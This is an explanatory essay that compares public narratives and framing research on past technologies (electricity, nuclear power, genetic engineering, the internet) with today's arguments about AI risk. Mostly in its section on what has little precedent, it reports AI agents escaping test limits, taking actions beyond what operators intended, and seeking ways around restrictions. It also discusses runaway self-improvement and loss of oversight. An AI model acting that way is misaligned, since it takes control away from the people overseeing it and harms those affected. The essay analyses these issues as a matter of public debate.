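# Recurring public narratives about new technologies and what they predict for AI risk debates

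## Public narratives, frames and the controversies compared

A public narrative is a widely repeated story about what a technology is, what it will do and who should decide about it. Electricity, nuclear power, genetic engineering and the internet each attracted several such stories, some hopeful and some frightening, and many closely resemble one another. People now tell similar stories about artificial intelligence (AI). Communication researchers and political scientists study these stories partly because legislators and regulators often have to act before anyone knows how dangerous a technology will be.

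People may also use the resemblance to make forecasts. Someone who thinks AI will develop like nuclear power might expect a bad accident, a collapse of public trust and decades of stalled construction. Someone thinking of electricity might instead expect some deaths, then a safety code, then general indifference. Both are forecasting by analogy, which means predicting a new case from earlier cases that seem similar. Judging these forecasts requires a fairly exact way to tell when two arguments made a century apart are the same.

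### Narratives and frames

People reuse stories about one technology for the next. A 1991 special report in the IAEA Bulletin, the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency, connected fears about the atom with older worries about alchemists, sorcerers, Faust and Frankenstein, men who pried unwisely into nature's secrets. The sorcerer's apprentice had mostly endangered himself, but journalists and science fiction authors spread an atomic version in which one careless experimenter could destroy everybody.

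A frame is narrower than a narrative. It is the central idea of what a controversy is about, and Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, stress that it also indicates what people should ignore. If a reactor leaks, one reporter might write about a machine that nobody can control, and another about a company that hid a fault to save money. Both articles may contain the same facts, but a reader of the first will wonder whether anyone should build reactors, while a reader of the second will want new managers and more inspectors.

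The most cited definition of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) breaks frames down into those four elements. In the article about the hidden fault, the problem is concealment, the cause is profit, the judgement is that the company betrayed its neighbours, and the remedy is independent inspection. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) quotes critics who find definitions of this type "too loose to have practical value", and complains that some studies list topics and call them frames. For example, "privacy" is a topic,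 while "companies are taking your private life without asking" is a frame.

Opposing sides of a controversy can use the same frame, and the most common mistake is to treat a frame as a position. Nisbet and Huge illustrate this with the ethics frame. An opponent of genetically modified crops can say that scientists are "playing God in the Garden" and violating the natural order, while a supporter can claim a moral duty to pursue a technology that might end world hunger. President George W. Bush made roughly the supporter's argument in 2003, when he urged European governments to drop their opposition to biotechnology for the sake of a continent facing famine. Both speakers treat the controversy as a moral question but disagree about which side is in the wrong.

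A rise in ethical talk about a technology shows that people have started to argue about something other than, say, prices or test results. It does not by itself show that opposition is growing. Such shifts matter because a dispute between rival frames is harder to end than an ordinary disagreement. According to *Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology*, scholars of public policy hold that facts cannot resolve a deadlocked controversy of this kind, because the two sides define the problem differently. For example, a better allergy test would not answer somebody who objects to tampering with nature.

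### How researchers measure frames

The standard method is content analysis. Nisbet and Huge's study of plant biotechnology is a good model of the procedure, which goes like this:

1. Choose a set of texts. They searched a news database for *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles up to the end of 2004, threw out duplicates and irrelevant items, and kept 767.
2. Write a codebook, which is a list of frames with instructions for recognising each one. They drew theirs from earlier studies, congressional testimony, government reports, websites and press articles, and tried it out in pilot studies.
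3. Score every article on every frame: 0 if the frame is absent, 1 if it is present, 2 if it dominates the article or appears in the lead.
4. Have two coders score the same sample separately and check that they agree. The sample here was 20 percent of the articles.
5. Average the scores for each period and plot them.

An invented example shows what the numbers mean. A town newspaper prints five articles about delivery drones in the year the drones arrive and five more four years later. A coder scores all ten for two frames, "economic development" and "runaway technology".

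| Frame | Scores, year one | Mean | Scores, year five | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.6 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1.0 |
| Runaway technology | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 | 1.2 |

By these figures, the newspaper has moved from covering drones mainly as business to covering them mainly as out of control. Nisbet and Huge read a mean of 1.0 or more as a frame that appears, on average, in every article. But the economic frame has a mean of exactly 1.0 in year five even though the fourth article does not contain it at all, because the second article scored 2. The mean also doesn't show how many articles were published, so researchers count them separately.

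Now let a second coder score the same ten articles for the runaway frame. The two coders agree on nine of them and differ on one, which the first scored 2 and the second scored 1. That is 90 percent agreement, which sounds fine, but some of it could be luck. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure Nisbet and Huge used, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

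Observed disagreement is 1 in 10, or 0.1. The chance figure comes from pooling all twenty scores, which are ten 0s, seven 1s and three 2s. Two scores drawn at random from the pool match with probability (10×9 + 7×6 + 3×2) ÷ (20×19), about 0.36, so they differ with probability 0.64. Alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.64, or about 0.84. This simple version treats every mismatch as equally bad. Nisbet and Huge reached .80 or higher on everything they coded, so the invented coders would meet the same standard.

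The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare frames. Suppose the first coder finds an ethics frame in one of the ten articles and scores it 1, while the second coder finds it in none. They still agree 90 percent of the time. But the pool holds nineteen 0s and a single 1, so two scores drawn at random from it differ with probability 0.1, and alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.1, which is zero. The coders did no better than chance at identifying the ethics frame, which the raw percentage doesn't show.

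Coders can agree closely and still be wrong, however. Coding is reliable if other people would get the same result from the same texts, and valid if the scores capture what they are supposed to capture. Kunjar and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work about "coder frames", which is that researchers who stay anchored to their first impressions may extract their own frames from the texts instead of the journalists'. Nisbet and Huge designed the codebook and were also the two coders. Their alpha shows that two people who had worked together for months read articles alike, but not whether strangers would have read them the same way.

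Using a language model for the job does not remove this problem. Kunjar and colleagues compared human coders, older machine-learning classifiers and generative models on coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States, using a collection of 3,314 articles. The human coders consistently outperformed the generative models, and on some tasks smaller language models did too. The generative models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may well have changed since. The researchers also found that they always needed some human checking to know which model suited which task, and this finding is likely to last longer.

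### What the scores leave out

A content analysis measures texts. It cannot show whether the texts changed anyone's mind, and people who cite framing studies forget this surprisingly often.

Press coverage of a technology can be a poor guide to public concern about it, as the StarLink affair shows. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Press attention to plant biotechnology rose to a record, but in the polls that Nisbet and Huge cite, Americans' concern about the technology stayed minimal.

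On the other side, Graves-Sandriman points to studies in which readers' and viewers' opinions of a technology often mirror the way the media frame it. This match has several possible explanations. Coverage may shape opinion, editors may print what their readers already believe, or editors and readers may both be reacting to the same accident. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, adds that people combine what they read with their party loyalties, their own experience and conversations with others, so the same frame can persuade one reader and annoy another.

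Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because the experimenter decides who reads what. The best-known ones, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, showed that people choose differently when the same information is worded differently. Researchers call this equivalence framing. Kunjar and colleagues give the example of telling smokers either that quitting will lengthen their lives or that continuing will shorten them. Public controversies over technology mostly involve emphasis framing, in which speakers raise different considerations. In the smoking example, one speaker might raise the danger to the smoker and another the danger to the smoker's children. Results from one kind of framing do not necessarily apply to the other.

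### Two lists of frames

Comparing controversies requires a common list. The one that most later work on technology goes back to comes from the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who studied American arguments about nuclear power in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They called their units "packages". A package has a frame at its centre, and around it the metaphors, catchphrases, historical examples, images and moral appeals that let an audience recognise the frame at once. There are seven:

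- *Progress*: nuclear power is part of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth.
- *Energy independence*: reactors at home free the country from foreign suppliers of fuel.
- *Devil's bargain*: the benefits are real, and so is the terrible price that will come due later.
- *Runaway*: the technology has escaped, or will escape, the control of the people who made it.
- *Public accountability*: companies that profit from reactors are deciding the risks for everyone else.
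- *Not cost-effective*: nuclear power costs more than it is worth.
- *Soft paths*: society should choose gentler and smaller-scale sources of energy, and waste less.

The list has remained useful. *Framing Nuclearity* (Mažeikienė, Kasperiūnienė and Tandzegolskienė, 2021) applied the same approach to Lithuanian news sites from 2018 to 2020, when Lithuania was dismantling its own reactors and arguing about a new plant just across the border in Belarus.

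Nisbet's general list for disputes about science grew out of the nuclear one, with additions from research on food and medical biotechnology. Graves-Sandriman counts eight frames in the version that Nisbet published with Dietram Scheufele in 2009:

- *Social progress*: the technology improves lives or solves problems, or fails to.
- *Economic development and competitiveness*: it brings growth and jobs, or costs and losses.
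- *Morality and ethics*: it is right or wrong, whatever it costs.
- *Scientific and technical uncertainty*: the issue is what experts know and do not know.
- *Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science*: a catastrophe may follow that nobody can call back.
- *Public accountability and governance*: the issue is who controls the technology, and whether they serve the public or themselves.
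- *Middle way or alternative path*: there is a compromise or a third option.
- *Conflict and strategy*: the issue is who is winning, and by what tactics.

The two lists do not match exactly. Nisbet insists that any frame can hold arguments for, against or neutral, which is clearly true of "economic development", but the name "not cost-effective" already implies a verdict. The general list also has no obvious counterpart to the devil's bargain, which is a loss, since many people think that a technology is worth having and will also end badly. New frames can emerge too, and Nisbet gives the example of public health, which became a way of talking about climate change although the general list did not predict it. Graves-Sandriman objects that such lists come from disputes about science-based technologies and may fit computing less well, and found that British newspapers also framed generative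 AI as "human-like", which is on neither list.

### The four older controversies and the argument over AI

*Electricity, 1880s and 1890s.* Companies strung high-voltage wires above the streets of New York, and the wires killed linemen and passers-by. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, told the public that alternating current, sold by his rival George Westinghouse, was too deadly for cities. The state had ordered the wires buried in 1884, but the city began tearing them down in earnest only after a lineman died in front of a crowd in October 1889. Alternating current became the standard anyway, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on a national electrical code.

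*Nuclear power, from the 1950s.* The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *nuclear power energy markets and proliferation* recounts how the United States promoted reactors at home and abroad under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, while the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Opponents feared accidents, radiation, waste and the spread of weapons. In 1974 Congress broke up the Commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 made the opponents' fears much harder to dismiss. Outcomes varied widely by country. Lithuania shut its only plant in two stages, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of entering the European Union, while about a hundred American reactors kept running.

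Scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 asked the National Institutes of Health to oversee their genetic engineering experiments, partly because they feared that Congress would legislate. People first worried that altered organisms would escape from laboratories, and later about allergies, wildlife and corporate control of food. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate the finished product rather than the method used to make it, and so created no new regulation. The European Union chose to regulate the method, and in 1998 set up a system for labelling and tracing modified products that kept most American ones out for years.

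*The internet, from the 1990s.* American parents and politicians feared above all that children would find pornography online. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to send minors indecent material over the internet, but the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law the next year as a violation of free speech. Section 230 of the same law survived, and it protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

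*AI.* The argument over AI's dangers is decades old, but it reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some critics worry chiefly about harm that is already happening, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. Others fear that people will use AI to make weapons, or that AI systems will escape human control, with human extinction as the worst case. Some who reject these fears consider talk of extinction speculative or a distraction from present harm, and some think delaying AI would lead to deaths by holding back medicine and economic growth. These camps overlap a good deal. For example, a person can want strict rules for hiring software and also dismiss the risk of extinction.

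## Arguments that a technology is dangerous, and their AI versions

Opponents of new technologies have relied on a fairly small set of arguments. Seven recur often, and each now has an AI version. Unlike a frame, an argument has premises and a conclusion, so a critic can point to the premise that is wrong. When speakers apply arguments about nuclear reactors to AI, the conclusion and imagery often stay the same, but the premises change a good deal.

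### It will run out of control

The runaway argument goes like this:

1. Once the process starts, it keeps itself going.
2. Nobody, its makers included, could stop it in time.
3. The result would be catastrophic and permanent.
4. So nobody should start it without good grounds for rejecting 1 or 2.

Physicists made this argument about the atom decades before anyone could build a bomb. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, a founder of nuclear physics, wrote that a tinkering scientist might stumble on a "suitable detonator" and set off the whole Earth. His research partner Ernest Rutherford reportedly joked that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares. Moynihan points out in *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth* that neither had any evidence. Both were partly trying to draw attention to a very young science.

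The possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere became a serious question in 1942, when Edward Teller raised it with a small group of physicists at Berkeley. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

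The fullest version of the calculation is in a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. The physicists compared two rates, and called their ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = energy the hot air loses per second ÷ energy it gains per second

Hot air gains energy when its nitrogen fuses and loses energy when its electrons emit X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. If the factor (energy loss divided by energy gain) stays above 1 at every temperature, a hot patch of air always cools and the fire goes out.

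Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most it could supply. They also assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and in a second version corrected this for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The physicists worried about temperatures around 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees.

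Bethe told Horgan that before the first test, in July 1945, he had been completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, writing that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on the reaction. Bethe's position is stronger, and I think most readers of the calculation would agree, because a bomb that is safe when nitrogen nuclei react at every collision is also safe when they react less often.

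Later measurements supported Bethe. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to test the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report assumed. The worry still lasted through years of weapons tests. The report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, ruled out dangerous temperatures except with bombs far larger than those then planned, and hydrogen bombs soon released up to a thousand times more energy than the first nuclear test. The three physicists had argued that another cooling effect would protect the air even at those temperatures, but they also called for more work.

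In a popular version of the story, the physicists knowingly accepted a tiny chance of ending the world. This version goes back to a 1959 magazine interview in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton's estimate of the odds, which Horgan gives as slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever".

Heads of government now make the AI version of the runaway argument. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon "improve itself without human direction", in ways that nobody can fully understand or guarantee to control. Self-improvement replaces burning nitrogen in premise 1. Burnham's support for premise 2 was a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models.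 *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's directors as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

The physicists knew what to compute and which assumptions would make the answer too pessimistic. The resemblance fails here because nobody has an equation for AI that weighs gains against losses. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, has urged companies to produce one before they release all-powerful systems, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). His own attempt gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That figure is closer to a considered opinion than to the 1946 result, because nobody can measure its inputs the way Oak Ridge measured nitrogen.

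A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws a different lesson, arguing that the physicists found the risk negligible before they went ahead, while the AI scientists now issuing warnings have not. This is a fair objection to citing the bomb as a false alarm, but the lack of a calculation showing that the risk from AI is negligible does not show that AI is dangerous.

The timing also differs, because the physicists faced a single test, whereas AI developers release one model after another. This gives developers more chances to notice trouble, but no obvious point at which to stop and calculate the risk. Burnham therefore asked for continuing control. He proposed that people be able to tell when a system is going wrong and intervene, that developers report incidents quickly, and that independent experts check the developers' work.

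### Its benefits will bind us to its harms

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote that nuclear engineers had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered almost limitless energy, and in return society would have to watch over reactors and waste for longer than most institutions last. Weinberg thought the bargain worth making. Opponents used the same reasoning to argue that society should refuse at the beginning, because the benefits come first and people arrange their lives around them, so by the time the harms arrive the benefits are too hard to give up.

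The AI version concerns dependence. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing based on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control. In the passive case, people stop exercising appropriate oversight, and no system has to resist them. A bank might let software approve its loans for ten years and then discover that it no longer employs anyone who could check the decisions.

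AI is in one respect easier to abandon than nuclear power. A bank can in principle switch off its AI software, while nuclear waste stays radioactive long after people stop using the electricity. But the owners of a reactor can decide to close it without relying on the reactor for advice, whereas a government that used AI for its economic forecasts, legal drafting and security assessments would be relying on AI for the judgement it needed to stop using it.

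### It crosses a natural or moral boundary

Some critics would object to a technology even if it were perfectly safe, because they believe people have no right to make or alter certain things, whatever the results. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked whether scientists had the right to act irreversibly against the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years merely to satisfy the curiosity and ambition of a few. Safety tests cannot refute this objection, so a defender of genetic engineering has to argue that there is no such limit, or that the work stays within it.

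Burnham's statement contains an argument of this type alongside the runaway one. Its core principle is that humans must "always retain control over AI systems", which would include a system that governed better than people do. Burnham may only have meant that no such system is in sight. Taken literally, though, the principle is about who ought to rule, and evidence about accidents has little bearing on it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) also cites research in which people see AI as a threat to human identity and agency.

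Chargaff's boundary was a natural one, between kinds of organism that evolution had kept apart. The AI boundary is one that people set, around a role they reserve for themselves. They have moved it before, as when machines took over chess and much of share trading, and few people now feel that this crossed a line. Anyone who makes the argument about AI therefore needs to explain why this role is different.

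### Its profiteers decide for everyone

The accountability argument holds that someone other than a technology's builders should decide whether its risks are acceptable. The builders collect most of the gains if it works, while other people suffer much of the harm if it fails, so the builders tend to underestimate the risk. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader made this case against nuclear power in 1974, when he gathered its opponents in Washington for a conference called Critical Mass. The argument works even for a technology with modest risks, which may be why people apply it so widely.

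In July, Fortune (2026) described the controls on AI as "largely in the hands of the firms that are developing the technology", and called this an obvious weakness. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the UK House of Commons, raised the issue that September, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the minister for AI whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, the chair of a public research funder called ARIA, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep both positions, calling this "a clear conflict of interest".

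The nuclear and AI versions differ in who holds the knowledge. The American government built reactors before companies did, and it licensed the commercial plants that followed. With AI the companies usually know first, so a government that wants to take the decision away from them still has to get the facts from them. Burnham says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", but to find out what was happening he pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. He also offered the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models and asked them to be transparent.

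### Its long-term effects are unknown

One argument is that people should wait to use a new technology until they know more about it, because harm may take years to appear and by then almost everyone will have had some exposure. In this general form, the argument applies to every new product, including harmless ones, so supporting it requires a specific reason to suspect that the technology causes slow harm.

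One argument that nuclear weapons were dangerous concerned radioactive debris. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, written for Los Alamos, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air worldwide. The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had warned the British government in 1940 that wind would carry radioactive material from a bomb and kill civilians, so Moynihan goes too far in writing that nobody clearly anticipated fallout while the idea of a burning planet was spreading. But their warning was secret, while newspapers had been printing stories about the Earth exploding since 1903.

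Makrehchi (2025) writes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that many AI systems are black boxes whose behaviour produces "unknown unknowns", which is a reason to suspect hidden harm. Makrehchi's remedies include outside audits and incident reports, which would at least uncover such harm sooner.

Long-term effects are easier to study for radiation than for AI. A radioactive isotope decays at a fixed rate, so doctors can follow exposed people for thirty years and their findings will still apply to the next group. AI companies replace their models within months, so a ten-year study of chatbot users would describe a product that nobody sells any more. However, nobody can recall fallout, while a company can withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon if it has kept the model on its own computers.

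### It will arm bad actors

John McPhee's book *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974) is about Theodore Taylor, a former nuclear weapons designer who feared that a small group could steal material from the civilian nuclear industry and make a bomb. His reasoning applies to any powerful tool. Some people want to kill on a large scale but lack the means. The technology would give them the means, and only one of them has to succeed, so somebody must control access even if nearly every user is harmless.

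Burnham wants AI "kept out of the hands of bad actors", and said that AI tools had probably enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although the investigation was still under way. Makrehchi names automated cyberattacks and new pathogens as the main dangers, and says the biggest difference from the nuclear case is that a bomb requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

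The argument that a dangerous technology could be stolen and misused is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons in one way, because the theft is harder to detect. Guards can count plutonium and notice when some is missing, but a thief can copy a model's files and leave the originals in place. Two other differences make the argument weaker for AI. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, whereas a stock of plutonium doesn't protect a city from a stolen bomb.

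### It will damage work and ordinary life

In 1811 textile workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames, which they blamed for lower wages and shoddy goods. Many of them had worked with machines all their lives, but they objected to how employers were using these ones. The general argument is that people's livelihoods and habits depend on existing arrangements, that the technology will break these up faster than people can build new ones, and that the winners will not compensate the losers. People who make this argument usually ask for protection or slower change, and rarely for a ban.

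The *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026) lists dangers of AI without guardrails, including communities "left behind", wealth and power "concentrated in fewer hands", and an online world increasingly unsafe for children, which parents already feared about the internet. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes a more radical argument. It supports AI as a tool but says the leading companies are instead aiming for systems that "can outcompete humans at most cognitive and economically valuable tasks".

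Makrehchi compares this with the Industrial Revolution, arguing that AI will take over tasks but leave most jobs in some form, and that people will concentrate on judgement, relationships and deciding which problems to solve. But a knitting frame could only knit, so workers who lost their trade could eventually move, often after years of hardship, to jobs that no machine could do. Such moves depend on there being work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. If the companies reach the goal that LabourList's writer describes, there will be much less of that work. If they fall well short, Makrehchi's comparison will probably hold. We cannot tell from the history of knitting frames which of these will happen.

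### Where each argument was strong

The table shows which of the seven arguments were made about each of the four older technologies and about AI. A blank means the argument was missing or played only a small part, and some of the blanks are debatable.

| Argument | Electricity | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will run out of control | | Reactors melt down | Altered organisms escape and multiply | | Systems improve themselves without human direction |
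| Its benefits bind us to its harms | | Power now, waste for later generations | Farmers come to depend on patented seed | | People stop overseeing systems they rely on |
| It crosses a boundary | | | Scientists "play God" with living things | | Machines take over decisions that belong to people |
| Its profiteers decide for everyone | Companies hang deadly wires over the streets | Companies and officials hide the risks | Seed companies control food | Websites profit from harmful material | Developers set their own limits |
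| Its long-term effects are unknown | | Low doses of radiation over decades | Allergies and damage to wildlife | | Black boxes behave in unforeseen ways |
| It will arm bad actors | | Weapons spread to more countries | Someone makes a new germ weapon | Criminals find victims online | Cyberattacks and new pathogens |
| It damages work and ordinary life | Wires kill linemen and passers-by | | Small farmers lose out | Children find pornography | Jobs disappear |

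The accountability argument is the only one that critics pressed hard against all five technologies. The bad-actor argument and the argument about work and ordinary life each have one blank cell in the table. Electricity's column has the most blank cells. Its critics had little need to speculate, because electric wires were killing people in public.

AI appears in every row of the table, partly because the term is so broad. Critics of "AI" may mean hiring software, chatbots for teenagers or a future system that outthinks everyone, and these probably attract different objections. The table also doesn't show how arguments change over time. Olds, in *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, found that American opponents of nuclear power used four successive packages of argument in 34 years, beginning with "Pandora's Box" and reaching "Devil's Bargain" only later.

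### What has little precedent

Four features of the AI debate do not fit well into any row of the table: the technology may pursue goals, it speeds up its own development, it may have interests of its own, and its builders warn publicly that it could kill everyone.

*Goals.* AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes act as if they were looking for a way around a barrier, which a chain reaction does not do. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the British parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" over the summer, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. People set each task but did not decide how the agent carried it out. Narayan added that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five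 months since late 2024. That is a little over fivefold growth a year.

Premise 2 of the runaway argument changes when a technology has goals. A capable agent might find a gap in whatever restriction its operators add, whereas a reactor does not get better at breaching walls when engineers thicken them. Whether the agent "wants" anything in the human sense matters less than whether it keeps producing new ways to finish its task. Altered microbes are the closest older case because they could evolve around obstacles, though without planning. Fiction has a much closer match in Frankenstein's creature, which had plans of its own, so the story was familiar long before any technology fitted it.

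*Self-acceleration.* Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so using AI to develop AI is new only in degree, but the degree matters a great deal. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI instantly finishes half of the work, the project still takes 50 days, because people must do the other half. If AI does nine-tenths, it takes 10 days. If AI does everything, human speed no longer limits the project, although computing power and slow experiments still do. This is why Burnham speaks of a "tipping point" at which AI development involves little or no human contribution.

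In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings. In the example above, a quarter of the work would save only about 26 days, but a share rising this fast would not stay at a quarter for long. The 26 percent also leaves out the work that people lead and AI speeds up.

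Nobody campaigned for the welfare of nuclear reactors, but Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which people show concern for the rights and welfare of AI systems. They also analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that people disagree about what sort of thing AI is, with views ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

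Such findings describe human perceptions and cannot show whether any system can be harmed. Genetic engineering provides a partial precedent. After the United States granted a patent in 1988 on a mouse altered to develop cancer, critics objected on the mouse's behalf. Everyone agreed that a mouse can suffer, but people disagree about whether an AI system can. A mistake in either direction could do harm, because people might mistreat a system that matters morally or give up control over one that does not.

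Some of the people who build AI warn that it could cause human extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher named Coxon went further when leaving Anthropic. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports Coxon as saying that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

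AI developers' warnings that their own technology could kill everyone are not entirely unprecedented, though people sometimes call them that. The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb kept the question of whether it could ignite the atmosphere secret during the war, but several of them spoke out afterward. Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, said on American radio in 1950 that a hydrogen bomb could be built to kill everyone on Earth. Joseph Rotblat, who had worked at Los Alamos, signed a 1955 manifesto with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warning that nuclear war might end the human race. But Rotblat had left the bomb project in 1944, and Szilard had moved into biology. Neither was selling the weapons, and both feared what governments would do with them.

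The gene-splicing scientists are a closer match in timing, because they published their concerns in 1974, before any accident. They asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. They feared new infections and cancers rather than extinction, and they mostly did stop. The leaders of the AI companies have publicly warned of extinction while continuing to develop and sell the technology, which no earlier group did.

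It is unclear how much these warnings prove. They invite regulation, which gives a company some reason to keep quiet, but they also advertise how powerful the product is, much as Soddy's remarks advertised physics. The former minister Darren Jones acknowledged claims of "marketing hype" when he called for a treaty in response to Coxon's warning. Coxon had just resigned and so had less to gain from advertising, which gives some weight to the testimony that the fear is sincere, although sincere people can still be wrong about the danger.

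### Why a familiar form shows nothing about truth

People use historical resemblance both to dismiss and to support arguments that AI is dangerous. Some point out that critics once said the same about a harmless invention, and others that experts were right to fear the atomic bomb, but neither side has examined the premises of the argument about AI.

The Los Alamos physicists considered two arguments that are almost identical in form. In both, a bomb releases something that spreads through the atmosphere and harms people far away. The argument about burning nitrogen is false because the air loses energy faster than the reaction supplies it. But radioactive debris does spread and harm people, and Moynihan notes that communities still suffer from the fallout of the tests. The 1946 report mentions both dangers within a few paragraphs, and a reader could not have told from their form alone which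 one to worry about.

Reassurances about a new technology can be as familiar, and as wrong, as warnings about it. In 1929 the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan wrote that energy from the atom might keep the corner popcorn seller going, and "that is all".

Tracing an argument to a foolish origin doesn't help to assess it either. Moynihan suggests that Teller may have thought of ignition in 1942 partly because Soddy's image had been circulating for forty years. If so, showmanship led to a question that physicists were right to check, and the answer depended on the properties of nitrogen.

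If most past warnings of disaster have failed, that is a reason to doubt new warnings of ordinary harms, because true and false alarms both leave records that someone can count. A sceptic might apply the same reasoning to extinction, but it does not work there, because nobody would survive a true alarm to count it. Suppose that ten past technologies had each carried a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody. Humanity would have survived all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the survivors would see a record of ten failed warnings, just as they would if there had never been any danger.

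## Arguments that the danger is exaggerated or that holding back costs more

People who think the danger from a new technology is exaggerated can dispute the evidence for it. For example, Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, asked Kaplan what the recent incidents with rogue AI agents had and had not shown. People can also make four other arguments, all older than AI, without knowing about any particular incident. These concern what is lost by waiting, how rivals will behave, the motives of whoever gives the warning, and the record of earlier warnings.

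### Progress will outweigh the harm

Delaying a useful technology harms people it would have helped, though usually nobody can name them. Supporters therefore complain that critics count only the harm from going ahead.

John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation in George W. Bush's White House, argued in 2004 that excessive caution after Three Mile Island had stopped the building of American nuclear reactors and left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner (2013), who recount his view in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that fear was only part of the cause. By September 1974, more than four years before the accident, utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by at least a year. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was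 growing slowly.

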